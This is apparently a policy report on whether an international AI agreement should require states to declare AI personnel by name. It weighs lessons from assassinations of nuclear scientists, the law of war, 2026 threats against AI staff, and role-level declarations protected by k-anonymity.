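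An earlier American plan shows that a list adds little to the risk for a famous scientist. In December 1944 the US intelligence service sent an agent, Moe Berg, to a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear programme. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that Germany was close to a bomb. It did not, and Berg did not shoot. Heisenberg had won a Nobel Prize and was speaking under his own name, so a leaked list would not have raised the chance of an attack above *p*₀, its level without a leak.

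### Whether killings stop weapons programmes

Jordan and Whitlark doubt that targeting scientists stops a country from getting nuclear weapons. They accept that it may delay a programme, but Iran may have thousands more scientists. The deaths can also create martyrs and rally support for the government, which may then want a bomb even more. After the early killings in Iran, Tobey (2012) similarly judged the advantages of assassination "modest at best" in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*. He also warned that assassinations could make it harder for inspectors to monitor a covert programme.

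The Institute for Science and International Security agrees that Iran could cope with the isolated killings before 2025, but argues that the losses of June 2025 were far more serious. Six of the 11 scientists on Israel's list were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once. Four knew about neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction, and at least three could simulate a nuclear explosion. Israel also destroyed laboratories, workshops and a copy of the programme's archive. The Institute argues that perhaps only a few people in such a secretive programme knew how the parts fitted together.

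Iranian officials disagreed about how bad the losses were. One said hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five, said Iran could fill their places but would need time.

Dino Garner, a defence analyst, makes the strongest claims for the killings in *We'll Go No More Enriching* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2026). He writes that Israeli intelligence had concluded that possibly fewer than 40 people could turn enriched uranium into a weapon, and he expects Iran to need years to recover their knowledge. But he concedes that Iran might build a cruder bomb, which the killings would do little to prevent. Such a bomb fires one piece of uranium into another and needs much less of the lost expertise.

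The Institute and Jordan and Whitlark are partly measuring different things, and both could be right, because a country can lose the ability to build a compact warhead for several years and still want one. Nobody can yet say how much of the delay came from the deaths, because Israel and the United States bombed the facilities in the same two wars. Comparing the nine programmes in Jordan and Whitlark's data would not settle this either, because states attack the programmes that worry them most, and those may advance further than others even if the killings slow them down.

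Fear may also keep people away from weapons work. The Institute thinks Israel's threats during the June 2025 war were meant to stop Iran from recruiting replacements, who would know that their own lives and perhaps their families' were at risk. Qaiumzadeh (2025), in *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science*, condemns the killings and expects fear to drive young researchers out of sensitive fields, including harmless ones. Neither source gives figures for how many people have left.

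In the early 1960s Israel sent letter bombs to German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt, and threatened some of their families. Most of the engineers left within a few years, which gives some support to the idea that attacks and threats can make scientists leave a weapons programme. However, West Germany had also offered them jobs at home, so the threats may not have been the main reason they left.

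The people on a list are in danger if an attacker believes that killing scientists works, even if it does not, because that belief gives the attacker a reason to steal the list. Israel's military described the scientists' deaths in June 2025 as "a significant blow to the regime's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction", so at least one government able to repeat such attacks believes they work. A full staff list would be most useful to such a government if it wanted to frighten recruits, since it could probably identify a dozen top experts without one.

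A list would also help with non-violent methods. Garner proposes persuading Iran's surviving scientists to defect, modelled on the programmes that found civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists. A commentary in War on the Rocks recommends "targeting adversarial AI talent" as part of an American strategy, partly on the basis of this weapons history. The phrase need not mean violence, but it suggests that interest in rivals' experts extends beyond nuclear weapons.

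### Scientists in the law of war

The law of war gives scientists no special status. In a war between states, an attacker may target members of the armed forces at any time, unless they have surrendered, are prisoners or are too badly wounded to fight. A physicist who belongs to the armed forces is therefore a lawful target even when asleep at home. Everyone else is a civilian, whom attackers may not target.

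The main exception is that civilians lose this protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. This rule is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but lawyers broadly agree that the exception also binds them as customary law. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to the law in the 2026 war, gives examples of direct participation, such as passing on information about targets or carrying weapons to fighters at the front, but treats general war production as too remote to count.

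The International Committee of the Red Cross set out a more detailed test in 2009, after five years of meetings with experts. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly.
- Its specific purpose is to support one side in the conflict at the expense of the other.

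Weapons scientists usually fail the condition about direct harm. Under the Red Cross's guidance, the harm must follow in a single causal step, and somebody still has to build, deploy and fire whatever a scientist designs. But according to a footnote in the guidance, some experts had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the war's outcome.

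Opinions on the June 2025 attacks depend largely on how far that footnote can be relied on. In *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Michael Schmitt, who took part in the meetings, leaned towards finding the attacks lawful but said he lacked the facts to be sure. He thinks merely possessing a nuclear weapon restricts what the enemy's forces dare to do, and that an indispensable contribution to building one could count as direct participation in hostilities. In doubtful cases he would decide against the civilian, because that encourages people to stay away from military work.

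Marten Zwanenburg reached the opposite conclusion a day later in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025). He points out that several experts at the 2006 Red Cross meeting insisted there had been a consensus since the Second World War that nuclear weapons experts keep their protection, however valuable they are. Only one expert is quoted as doubting this for extreme cases. Zwanenburg adds that perhaps no individual today matters as much as Robert Oppenheimer did to the first atomic bomb. Even a supporter of the exception would have to show that a particular scientist was that important.

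Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann go further in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), arguing that any deliberate killing of these scientists was a war crime. They call the American position a minority view. One of the main sources for that position is a 1989 legal memorandum by Hays Parks, an army lawyer. Parks suggested asking whether a government had excused a civilian from military service because the person was more valuable in a civilian job. He gave a scientist in a key position in a vital weapons programme as a prime example.

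Israel's foreign ministry gave two justifications in an August 2025 paper, reprinted in JUSTICE (2026). It argued that some of the scientists belonged to the armed forces. It also argued that others, who worked for SPND on developing and assembling nuclear weapons, took a direct part in hostilities because they had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and were using it to achieve a pivotal effect on the conflict. That wording closely resembles the Red Cross footnote, which recorded a doubt among experts and did not lay down a rule.

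Iran rejects the argument, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs treats the attacks as violations of humanitarian law in *Brazen Attack on International Law*. Zarneshan calls Israel's reading of the exception expansive and one-sided in *ترور هدفمند دانشمندان هسته‌ای در حملة اسرائیل علیه ایران*. He adds that the IAEA had repeatedly said it had no conclusive evidence that Iran was diverting nuclear material to military use. If no weapons work was under way, the scientists could hardly have taken part in hostilities through it.

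On balance, published opinion seems to favour protection for civilian scientists, but a determined government can find respectable lawyers who disagree. Israel's High Court took a broad view of direct participation in hostilities in its targeted killings case, though it did not consider scientists. As Tobey expected in 2012, the law may therefore restrain a state already reluctant to kill scientists but do little to stop one that thinks its survival is at stake.

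In peacetime a state cannot invoke such an exception, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. These peacetime rules would apply in most years of an arms agreement. But governments can disagree about when a war is going on. Israel says it had been in an armed conflict with Iran for years before June 2025. Zwanenburg doubts that the conflict had continued after the two countries last exchanged fire in October 2024.

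A personnel declaration could support either side of the legal argument. In deciding whether a scientist was a direct participant in hostilities, Schmitt would consider whether they belonged to an established weapons programme, what they did there, how critical the work was and whether they knew its purpose. Being forced into the work by their government would not change Schmitt's assessment. A declaration that gives names and detailed roles would provide much of the information needed for this assessment, and an attacker could use a warhead designer's entry to justify a strike. An entry describing someone as a civilian doing permitted research would make a strike on them harder to justify, if the attacker believed it.

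## Threats to people who build AI

States carried out most of the known attacks on weapons scientists, but the people who have attacked or threatened AI company staff have mostly acted on their own. Nearly all the evidence dates from 2026, and it ranges from security footage of a firebomb to a remark that was probably a joke. Governments have tried to recruit AI staff and have restricted their travel. It is unclear whether any government has killed someone for working on AI.

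### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, setting a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, prosecutors allege, the same man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

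Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas who was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The federal complaint alleges that the document called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses that "purported to belong to" several of them (summarised in U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Another part of the document discussed the danger of AI to humanity (The Journal, *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*, 2026).

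The suspect apparently wanted others to use the list. He asked readers to join his movement, and that day he emailed a version of the document to representatives of his former college. If any of the addresses were wrong or out of date, he also put whoever lived there in danger.

He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. California has charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, charges that carry 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, Newsday reported. The judge barred him from contacting Altman, OpenAI or other AI executives if he leaves jail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

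In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. A phone call about a hotel room is weak evidence of a conspiracy. On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The defence says the suspect was suffering from acute psychosis during the attack.

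The evidence that an attack took place is strong, since there is video of it and police made an arrest within hours. The dispute is mainly about the suspect's state of mind and how serious the charges should be. If the complaint is accurate, a 20-year-old pizzeria worker had compiled a target list of AI leaders without relying on a list created under a treaty, which matters more than that dispute for judging the danger of such lists.

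### From a name to an address

In the United States, an attacker who knows a person's name can often buy their home address from a people-search website. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state legislator, and her husband at their home. According to a federal affidavit, the suspect had notebooks that listed dozens of officials and several people-search services.

A leaked list is more dangerous for AI staff in California than Iran's experience might suggest. Israel had to use spies and years of surveillance to find out where Iranian scientists lived. A private attacker in the United States who knew whom to look up might only need to pay for a search. A common name offers some protection, since a search may return hundreds of people, but a birth date or middle name in the declaration would remove most of that protection.

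The people on the suspect's list were executives and investors whose names are already in the news, so a leaked declaration would add almost nothing to their risk. It could add more to the risk of an engineer who has never given an interview. The man who attacked Altman's home could probably have found some engineers' names on research papers, but he seems to have chosen the people he held responsible for AI, so having more names would not necessarily have changed his choice.

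### Other threats in 2026

Two days after the firebombing, two people allegedly fired at Altman's home from a car. Police caught them, but it was unclear whether they had meant to target Altman, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Earlier that month, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". The motive in Indianapolis is much clearer, but the councillor had no role in building AI.

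On 15 April a man followed an employee through the doors of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had an envelope marked with a senior executive's name, and told a guard that he needed to warn someone and that the executive was "going to be killed". The incident ended without violence or an arrest. The Wall Street Journal saw records of it and described it in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). The man may have been making a threat, passing on a real warning or suffering from a delusion.

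Ordinary employees have received threats too. Ellis and colleagues report that a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin the children of its employees. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The man didn't need names to threaten everyone at the company, but anyone carrying out such a threat would have to find particular families, and a staff list would help.

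The only figure for the overall trend comes from Liferaft, a company that monitors the internet for corporate clients. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reports that Liferaft found a sevenfold rise in threats against AI executives and data centres between late February and May 2026. Liferaft sells protection against such threats, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. The period also includes the attack on Altman's home, which probably prompted a lot of angry talk online.

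Some threats are not serious. In December 2026, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He had apparently been joking after the chatbot's answers frustrated him, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). A count of threats would not distinguish him from someone buying kerosene for an attack.

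Other attackers have targeted property. In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*). People who want to attack property need a building's location, which a staff list would give them only if it included workplaces.

### The risk to less visible engineers

None of these incidents injured an engineer, but that is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If 5,000 technical staff all went a year without being attacked, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000 a year, six times the 1 in 10,000 assumed in the earlier example of added exposure. At that higher risk, the chance of a year with no attacks would be about 5 percent, since (1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The true risk is probably much lower.

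Better protection for executives could also push attackers towards their staff. Il Post reports that almost 40 percent of the leading technology companies disclosed spending on executive security in 2025, up from about 27 percent four years earlier. Some of the money protects managers known for central roles in AI development. Companies are unlikely to pay for guards at the homes of thousands of engineers, so an attacker deterred by a chief executive's security might target an employee instead, if he could identify one.

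Nobody has shown that unknown AI engineers are being targeted, and there is good reason to doubt it would be common. Someone who wants publicity or revenge gains less from attacking an unknown engineer than a well-known person. A published list could change that by identifying the engineer as one of the people building a dangerous technology, especially if the agreement that required the list described the work as a threat to humanity. A confidential list would not have that effect unless it leaked to the public.

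### AI specialists who died in Iran and France

The AI specialist among the Iranian scientists reported dead in June 2025 was probably a bystander, because the explosion was in a building opposite his home and Israel did not name him among the scientists it had killed. Israel may still have targeted him and chosen not to name him.

His profession is weak evidence of a motive, because bombing a large city will kill people in many professions. If one adult in 1,000 in Tehran worked on AI and the strikes killed 500 civilian adults at random, the chance that at least one of the dead worked on AI would be about 39 percent. If Israel had been targeting AI researchers, it would probably have killed more than one or two, as it did with explosives experts.

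A case from the 2026 war is harder to interpret. On 23 March an air strike on the home of Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of control engineering in Tehran, killed him and two of his children. Reports described him as an expert on missiles, air defence or AI, and one of his papers was about detecting hostile drones. He may well have been the target, since the strike hit his home, but Iran's enemies would have had reason to kill an air defence specialist whether or not he used AI.

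An AI personnel declaration that defined AI work broadly would include engineers who apply machine learning to weapons. In a war, these engineers would be in more danger than someone who trained chatbots. The declaration might also reveal a military role that readers could only suspect from an engineer's published papers.

Iranian state media also blamed Israel for the death of Ali Ehsanian in Nice in June 2026. An accusation from one side in a war does not establish how he died, and it is not enough to count the case as an assassination unless French investigators conclude that it was one. Such a finding would be important evidence because it would show that a state was willing to kill an Iranian specialist in a European city, far from any air campaign.

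### Recruitment, spying and travel limits

There is better evidence that states want AI staff for what they know. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into how companies are responding. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and enclosed areas in its offices. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the superintelligence laboratory's building.

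Anthropic also told investors in its share listing documents that people using false identities had applied to work there, and warned that competitors or state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined. Companies have to disclose such risks and have little reason to play them down, so the warning does not show how often such pressure occurs. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence because Anthropic said this had already happened. Constantin also mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis to armed forces.

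In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The device was inside toilet paper behind a television, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, prosecutors also alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with the engineer through 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. One message to him allegedly read "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Prosecutors argued that this made him a flight risk, which his lawyers dispute. The judge ordered him held until trial. Offering someone a job is legal, and the allegation does not establish that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recording.

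The recruiter evidently knew where the engineer worked without an official list. Governments can often learn where their citizens abroad work through consulates, scholarships or relatives. A list would be more useful for finding foreigners whom a recruiter had no other reason to notice, especially if it also showed who had recently left a laboratory.

China has tried to limit such approaches by keeping its AI experts at home. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might have them detained as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive in 2018 at Washington's request. The next month, The Information reported that the parent company of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was holding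 some employees' passports.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. These reports rely mainly on unnamed sources, but they come from separate newsrooms and describe the same policy becoming stricter. An exit ban is much stricter than advice against travelling abroad, because the person cannot ignore it.

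Travel limits would make it harder for an inspectorate to interview researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding interviews in neutral locations, but a government that holds a researcher's passport can decide whether the interview takes place. It can also justify a refusal by citing the researcher's fear of arrest abroad, which may be real. Inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem, as their right to interview scientists abroad was useless because no scientists left in time.

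China chose whom to restrict without an international declaration, but a declaration could make matters worse by giving officials a definite group to control. If inspectors could ask to interview anyone on the list, officials might restrict everyone on it, including junior staff they had previously ignored.

### How much is already public

In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, showed how much outsiders can learn about DeepSeek's researchers. They took the names of just over 200 people from five of the company's papers and looked up their careers in a public database of academic publications. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had at some point been affiliated with an American institution. About 30 had contributed to all five papers.

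Zegart and Johnston wanted to know where China's AI talent came from, but a foreign intelligence service could use the same method to look for recruits. Without spying, it could start with people who had lived in the United States and probably still had friends there, and treat the people named on all five papers as the core of the company.

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model made the company's researchers and engineers easier to identify by listing them separately from data annotators and business staff. It also marked people who had left with an asterisk. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 likewise grouped contributors by their work and identified many of the team leaders. Inspectors would want these kinds of details in a named declaration, and both companies published them voluntarily.

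Not all companies have started publishing fewer names. Google credited 1,135 people for Gemini 1.5 but more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. However, a very long author list can hide which people are important, because it credits someone who spent a week on testing in the same way as someone who designed the training run.

Private organisations also make lists of important people who work on AI. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a list of top AI researchers that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had spent months compiling so that he could hire them. The following month an investor posted online what he said was a list of the 44 people on Meta's new superintelligence team, supplied by an anonymous employee. If the list was genuine, the team's roster leaked without hacking within weeks of the team's creation.

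### What an official list would add

An official list would be more complete than published credits. Even if all 2,708 contributors whom Scher and colleagues counted still worked in the field, the credits would omit about 2,300 of the estimated 5,000 technical staff. Many of those omitted can already be found through public profiles on networking sites. An official list would therefore help an attacker most with laboratories that publish nothing and discourage their staff from describing their work online.

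An official declaration updated every few months would also be more current than public sources. A paper shows what someone was doing a few months before it appeared, and the person may have changed jobs since. If a quarter of the people on a public roster changed jobs each year, only about 24 percent of the entries would still be right after five years. A recruiter could find it more useful to learn that an expert had just lost a job than to learn the expert's name.

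A government's confirmation that a person matters could be the most dangerous addition. Suppose that all of the roughly 150 people in David Luan's estimate were among those 2,708 contributors. An attacker who picked a name at random would have about a 1 in 18 chance of finding one of them, whereas a declaration that marked the essential people would remove the guesswork. The declaration would help a competent intelligence service less than it would help an amateur, because the service could already narrow the search much further by looking for team leaders and repeated authorship. But even a good service can be wrong about who runs a project, and a declaration signed by the other government would settle the question.

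An agreement could make these additions more valuable over time. The public roster exists because AI companies publish papers, compete for staff and let employees advertise their jobs. If an agreement banned much of the research, the papers would stop and some of the remaining work would probably move into secret government laboratories. Outsiders would then know less each year about who worked on AI, which would lower *p*₀, while the declaration would stay current. After ten years, the declaration could be the best available guide to the people in the field, even if it added little to the risk in its first year.

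## Treaty practice: declaring fewer people, or roles instead of names

States have rarely agreed to tell one another who does their sensitive work. The main agreements on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons deal mostly with places, materials and activities. People appear in them as headcounts or as staff whom inspectors may meet at a site. An AI agreement could follow that practice or name only a small group. Either option would expose fewer people than a full named declaration, but both protect people less than they first appear to.

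### What existing agreements require

The closest thing to a role-level declaration is a form that members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to file every April. The convention permits research on defence against biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Its members decided in 1986 to exchange information, and they expanded the forms considerably in 1991. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) reproduces the forms. For each major biodefence facility, a state gives the total number of staff, how many are military and civilian, how many are scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff, and which scientific disciplines are represented.

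The guide includes an example adapted from a German return. The German armed forces' Institute of Microbiology had 65 staff, 41 military and 24 civilian. They comprised 21 scientists, 38 technicians and six administrative and support staff. The form keeps these two breakdowns separate, so a reader cannot tell how many of the scientists were civilians. This gives some protection, since a combined table might have shown a category with only one person. However, the list of disciplines could make individuals easier to identify, because Germany listed nine for 21 scientists and some may have had only one or two specialists.

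On the same form, states list the papers the facility published in the past year, with their authors. The German return therefore counts 21 scientists without naming them, then lists authors by name a few lines away. Some of these authors may be outside collaborators, and all the names were already public, so the list adds little for anyone who follows the field. It could still save a less expert attacker from having to work out who publishes from a military laboratory. By default only other member states can read the returns, though some governments publish theirs.

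The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States must declare chemical weapons in great detail, including the coordinates of each storage site. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) lets inspectors interview anyone who works at a facility, but only "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party". The representatives can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team sends the question to the state in writing, and the state answers instead of the employee.

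If the government hears every answer in an interview, an employee who knows of a violation has no private way to report it there, but the government also has less reason to suspect the employee of having revealed a secret. This trade-off may be acceptable at a chemical plant, where inspectors can check many answers against samples and records. It would be worse in AI research, where a conversation may be the only evidence that a banned project exists.

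The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives the agency more information and access than ordinary safeguards do, focuses on sites and activities. States declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material. For each project, IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) recommends giving the organisation, the address, the project's title and aims, and a short description of the work. The recommended details do not include staff names. If the agency asks about a location that may be connected with a declared site, the protocol requires the state to make every reasonable effort to identify the "person or entity" working there, but a company's name would be enough.

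Leaving out names protects some scientists much better than others. One of the guidelines' invented examples is a project to simulate nuclear fuel at a university's engineering school. Anyone who knew the project's title and the department could probably find the team through its publications. A team in a secret laboratory would be much harder to identify from the same details.

Arms control has managed without naming people partly because weapons are physical objects. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched the trucks that left it. They were looking for banned missiles and did not need to know who worked inside. Inspectors could not watch for a better training algorithm in the same way.

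### Why inspectors' names are different

Governments have been much more willing to name their inspectors. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, each side gave the other lists of up to 400 inspectors and up to 300 monitors, who watched certain facilities continuously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* shows that these lists included full names, dates and places of birth, and passport numbers where available. The United States published fewer details about several of the Iranians it sanctioned in 2019. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also receive the names, nationalities, ranks and professional backgrounds of proposed inspectors, and may reject any of them.

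A host government needs to know whom it is letting in, and the inspectors get legal protection in return. Under both treaties they have the inviolability of diplomats, so the host may not arrest or detain them. Their immunity for official acts continues after they go home. Under START I, each government also had its own people on a list, which gave it a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. These arrangements still depended on political relations. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a later treaty with similar inspections, in February 2023, and the treaty's extension ran only until 5 February 2026, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement* (2024).

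An AI agreement could give scientists some of the protection inspectors have by forbidding states to punish anyone for answering inspectors' questions. This would be harder to enforce than inspectors' own immunity. If a host country arrests a foreign inspector, the inspector's government can protest, expel people in return or leave the treaty. But a scientist is most likely to be coerced by their own government, and no other government has the same duty to defend them. Immunity from arrest also doesn't protect anyone from assassination.

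### Names as a response to violations

None of the three agreements calls for its ordinary members to submit anything like the list the Security Council demanded from Iraq. Iraq's position was also unusual because it had lost a war, had hidden weapons from earlier inspectors and was facing an invasion.

In September 2005 the IAEA told its board that it needed access to individuals in Iran, and acknowledged that this went beyond Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The agency's founding statute gives inspectors access "to any person". However, Goldschmidt (2008), who had previously run the department responsible for inspections, wrote in *IAEA Safeguards* that the agency's staff had not felt able to use that power.

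Goldschmidt proposed a standing Security Council resolution that would apply only to states that the IAEA found in breach of their obligations. Such a state would have to identify the people and organisations that had done its fuel-cycle research since it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and give inspectors access to individuals. These requirements would end once the agency concluded that the state had declared everything.

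An AI agreement that required every member to declare personnel by name would therefore start with a demand that nuclear diplomats have made only of suspected or proven violators. Governments might accept it if they feared AI enough, but negotiators could not present it as normal practice.

Waiting for a violation has drawbacks too. A state under suspicion is more likely to expect an attack, so its scientists are in more danger just when it has to name them. Inspectors might also lack older records like those that exposed the gaps in Iraq's lists.

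### Covering fewer people

If an agreement does require names, the simplest way to reduce the risk is to require fewer of them. A leaked list of 150 people would endanger far fewer than a list of all 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. But a list of the 150 most important people would also save an attacker some of the work that Israel's analysts had to do in Iran to identify key people.

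A longer list may make assassination less likely for the leading experts while exposing thousands of their colleagues to harassment and coercion. Killing someone in another country can take years of preparation. An attacker able to kill ten people would want the ten most valuable, but ten names picked blindly from 5,000 would include only 0.3 of the top 150 on average. Threatening emails take almost no effort to send, so an attacker with 5,000 addresses could write to everyone. A government could also watch or restrict everyone on the list.

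A long list gives leading experts little protection in an open field such as AI, because an attacker can use public career records to rank the names by importance.

A shorter list also helps inspectors use their time well. Suppose they can hold 200 interviews a year, and ten of the declared staff secretly work on a banned project. If the inspectors choose at random from 5,000 names, they have about a one in three chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If they choose from a list of 500 that includes all ten, the chance is over 99 percent. The people they interview may lie, but the interview gives inspectors a chance to catch the lie.

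That advantage disappears if the state can keep those ten people off the list, and a narrow rule makes this easier. If the rule covers only senior researchers, a laboratory can give the work to people with junior titles. If it covers only certain projects, the state can describe a project as something else.

The Additional Protocol exempts basic research. To identify it, the IAEA suggests that states ask whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application relates to a nuclear process the protocol covers. A chemist who measures reaction rates to help develop a way of reprocessing spent fuel is covered, but one who does similar work to recover a medical isotope is not. Both could use much the same skills and equipment, so the answer depends heavily on the purpose the state reports. An AI agreement would face similar arguments over research that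 can make a model both safer and more capable.

The biological forms have a different loophole. States declare only facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence, and the form gives no percentage. A government could put a small defence team in a large public health laboratory and argue that the laboratory did not need to be declared.

Negotiators could make such moves easier to notice by combining a short list of names with headcounts for the jobs just below the threshold. If the number of named people fell from 150 to 120 while the next category grew by 30, inspectors would know where to start asking questions. The declaration would not identify anyone outside the named group.

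A state could also name only people whose work is already public and report just the number of others. This would add almost nothing to anyone's risk, but it would be of little use, because inspectors could compile the same list themselves and a state that wanted to cheat would choose people nobody had heard of.

### A laboratory with 150 staff in 12 roles

A role-level declaration omits names, but it can still identify people. In this invented example, an AI laboratory has 150 staff in 12 roles. The right-hand column shows what the state would declare if every role had to contain at least ten people.

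| Role | Staff | With at least ten people per role |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | 34 | 34 |
| Data engineers | 26 | 26 |
| Model testers | 22 | 22 |
| Hardware engineers | 18 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning researchers | 16 | 16 |
| Software tool developers | 12 | 12 |
| Algorithm researchers | 6 | Merged into "research", 10 |
| Chip-efficiency specialists | 4 | Merged into "research", 10 |
| Security staff | 8 | Merged into "management and support", 12 |
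| System architects | 2 | Merged into "management and support", 12 |
| Chief scientist | 1 | Merged into "management and support", 12 |
| Head of training | 1 | Merged into "management and support", 12 |

Without the minimum, the entries for the chief scientist and the head of training effectively identify them, because anyone can search career websites and conference programmes for the people who give those titles. The exact count also helps an attacker look for the two system architects. If he finds one online, he knows there is one more, and once he finds the other he can stop looking.

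The minimum of ten prevents this simple match. Privacy researchers call this *k*-anonymity, meaning that nobody can use the published details to distinguish a person from at least *k* − 1 others. Here *k* is ten. An attacker who knew only that the head of training was among the 12 people in "management and support" would have a 1 in 12 chance of picking the right person.

But the merged categories hide changes that inspectors would want to see. Suppose the laboratory sends its four chip-efficiency specialists to a secret site and hires four more algorithm researchers. The full declaration would show one role falling from four people to zero and another rising from six to ten, while the merged declaration would still show ten people in "research". The merged declaration lists only the six biggest roles separately, and these are the least sensitive in this example.

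### Groups that share a sensitive trait

A group of ten may protect nobody if everyone in it has the same secret. Suppose the agreement restricts the work of all ten people in "research", and the declaration says so. An attacker who finds a chip-efficiency specialist from this laboratory on a career website then knows that the person does restricted work, even without knowing which of the ten entries is theirs.

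The same problem would arise if a weapons laboratory declared ten detonation experts at one address. An attacker who wanted to stop their work could bomb the building without learning any of their names. Raising the minimum to 20 or 50 would not help if everyone in the larger group did the same kind of work in the same place.

The usual remedy is to group people with different sensitive traits together. The laboratory could merge "research" with "management and support" and declare 22 people, ten of whom do restricted work. Inspectors would still learn that ten people did such work, but an attacker who knew only that someone belonged to the group would have a 45 percent chance of being right if he guessed that they did. Before the merger, he could be certain about anyone in "research". The protection fails if the attacker can look up people's careers, because he can then easily tell an algorithm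 researcher from a security guard.

Frequent updates create another weakness, because an attacker can compare one declaration with the next. If a category grows from 12 people to 13 in the same quarter that an engineer announces a new job at the laboratory, the attacker can guess that the engineer works in that category. Suppose the laboratory hires 30 people a year, spread evenly over its eight merged categories. Each category then gains an average of about one person a quarter, who is easy to match, but nearly four a year, who are harder to tell apart. Annual updates would therefore protect new staff better than quarterly ones, but inspectors could be up to a year late in noticing a change.

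### Naming people on request

The IAEA followed Iraq's centrifuge experts from one job to another. Inspectors who receive only headcounts cannot do this, or choose before they arrive whom to interview. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state gets at least 24 hours' notice before inspectors enter the country to visit a declared weapons site. In that time a manager could send an awkward witness on leave, and without a list the inspectors might never learn that the person existed.

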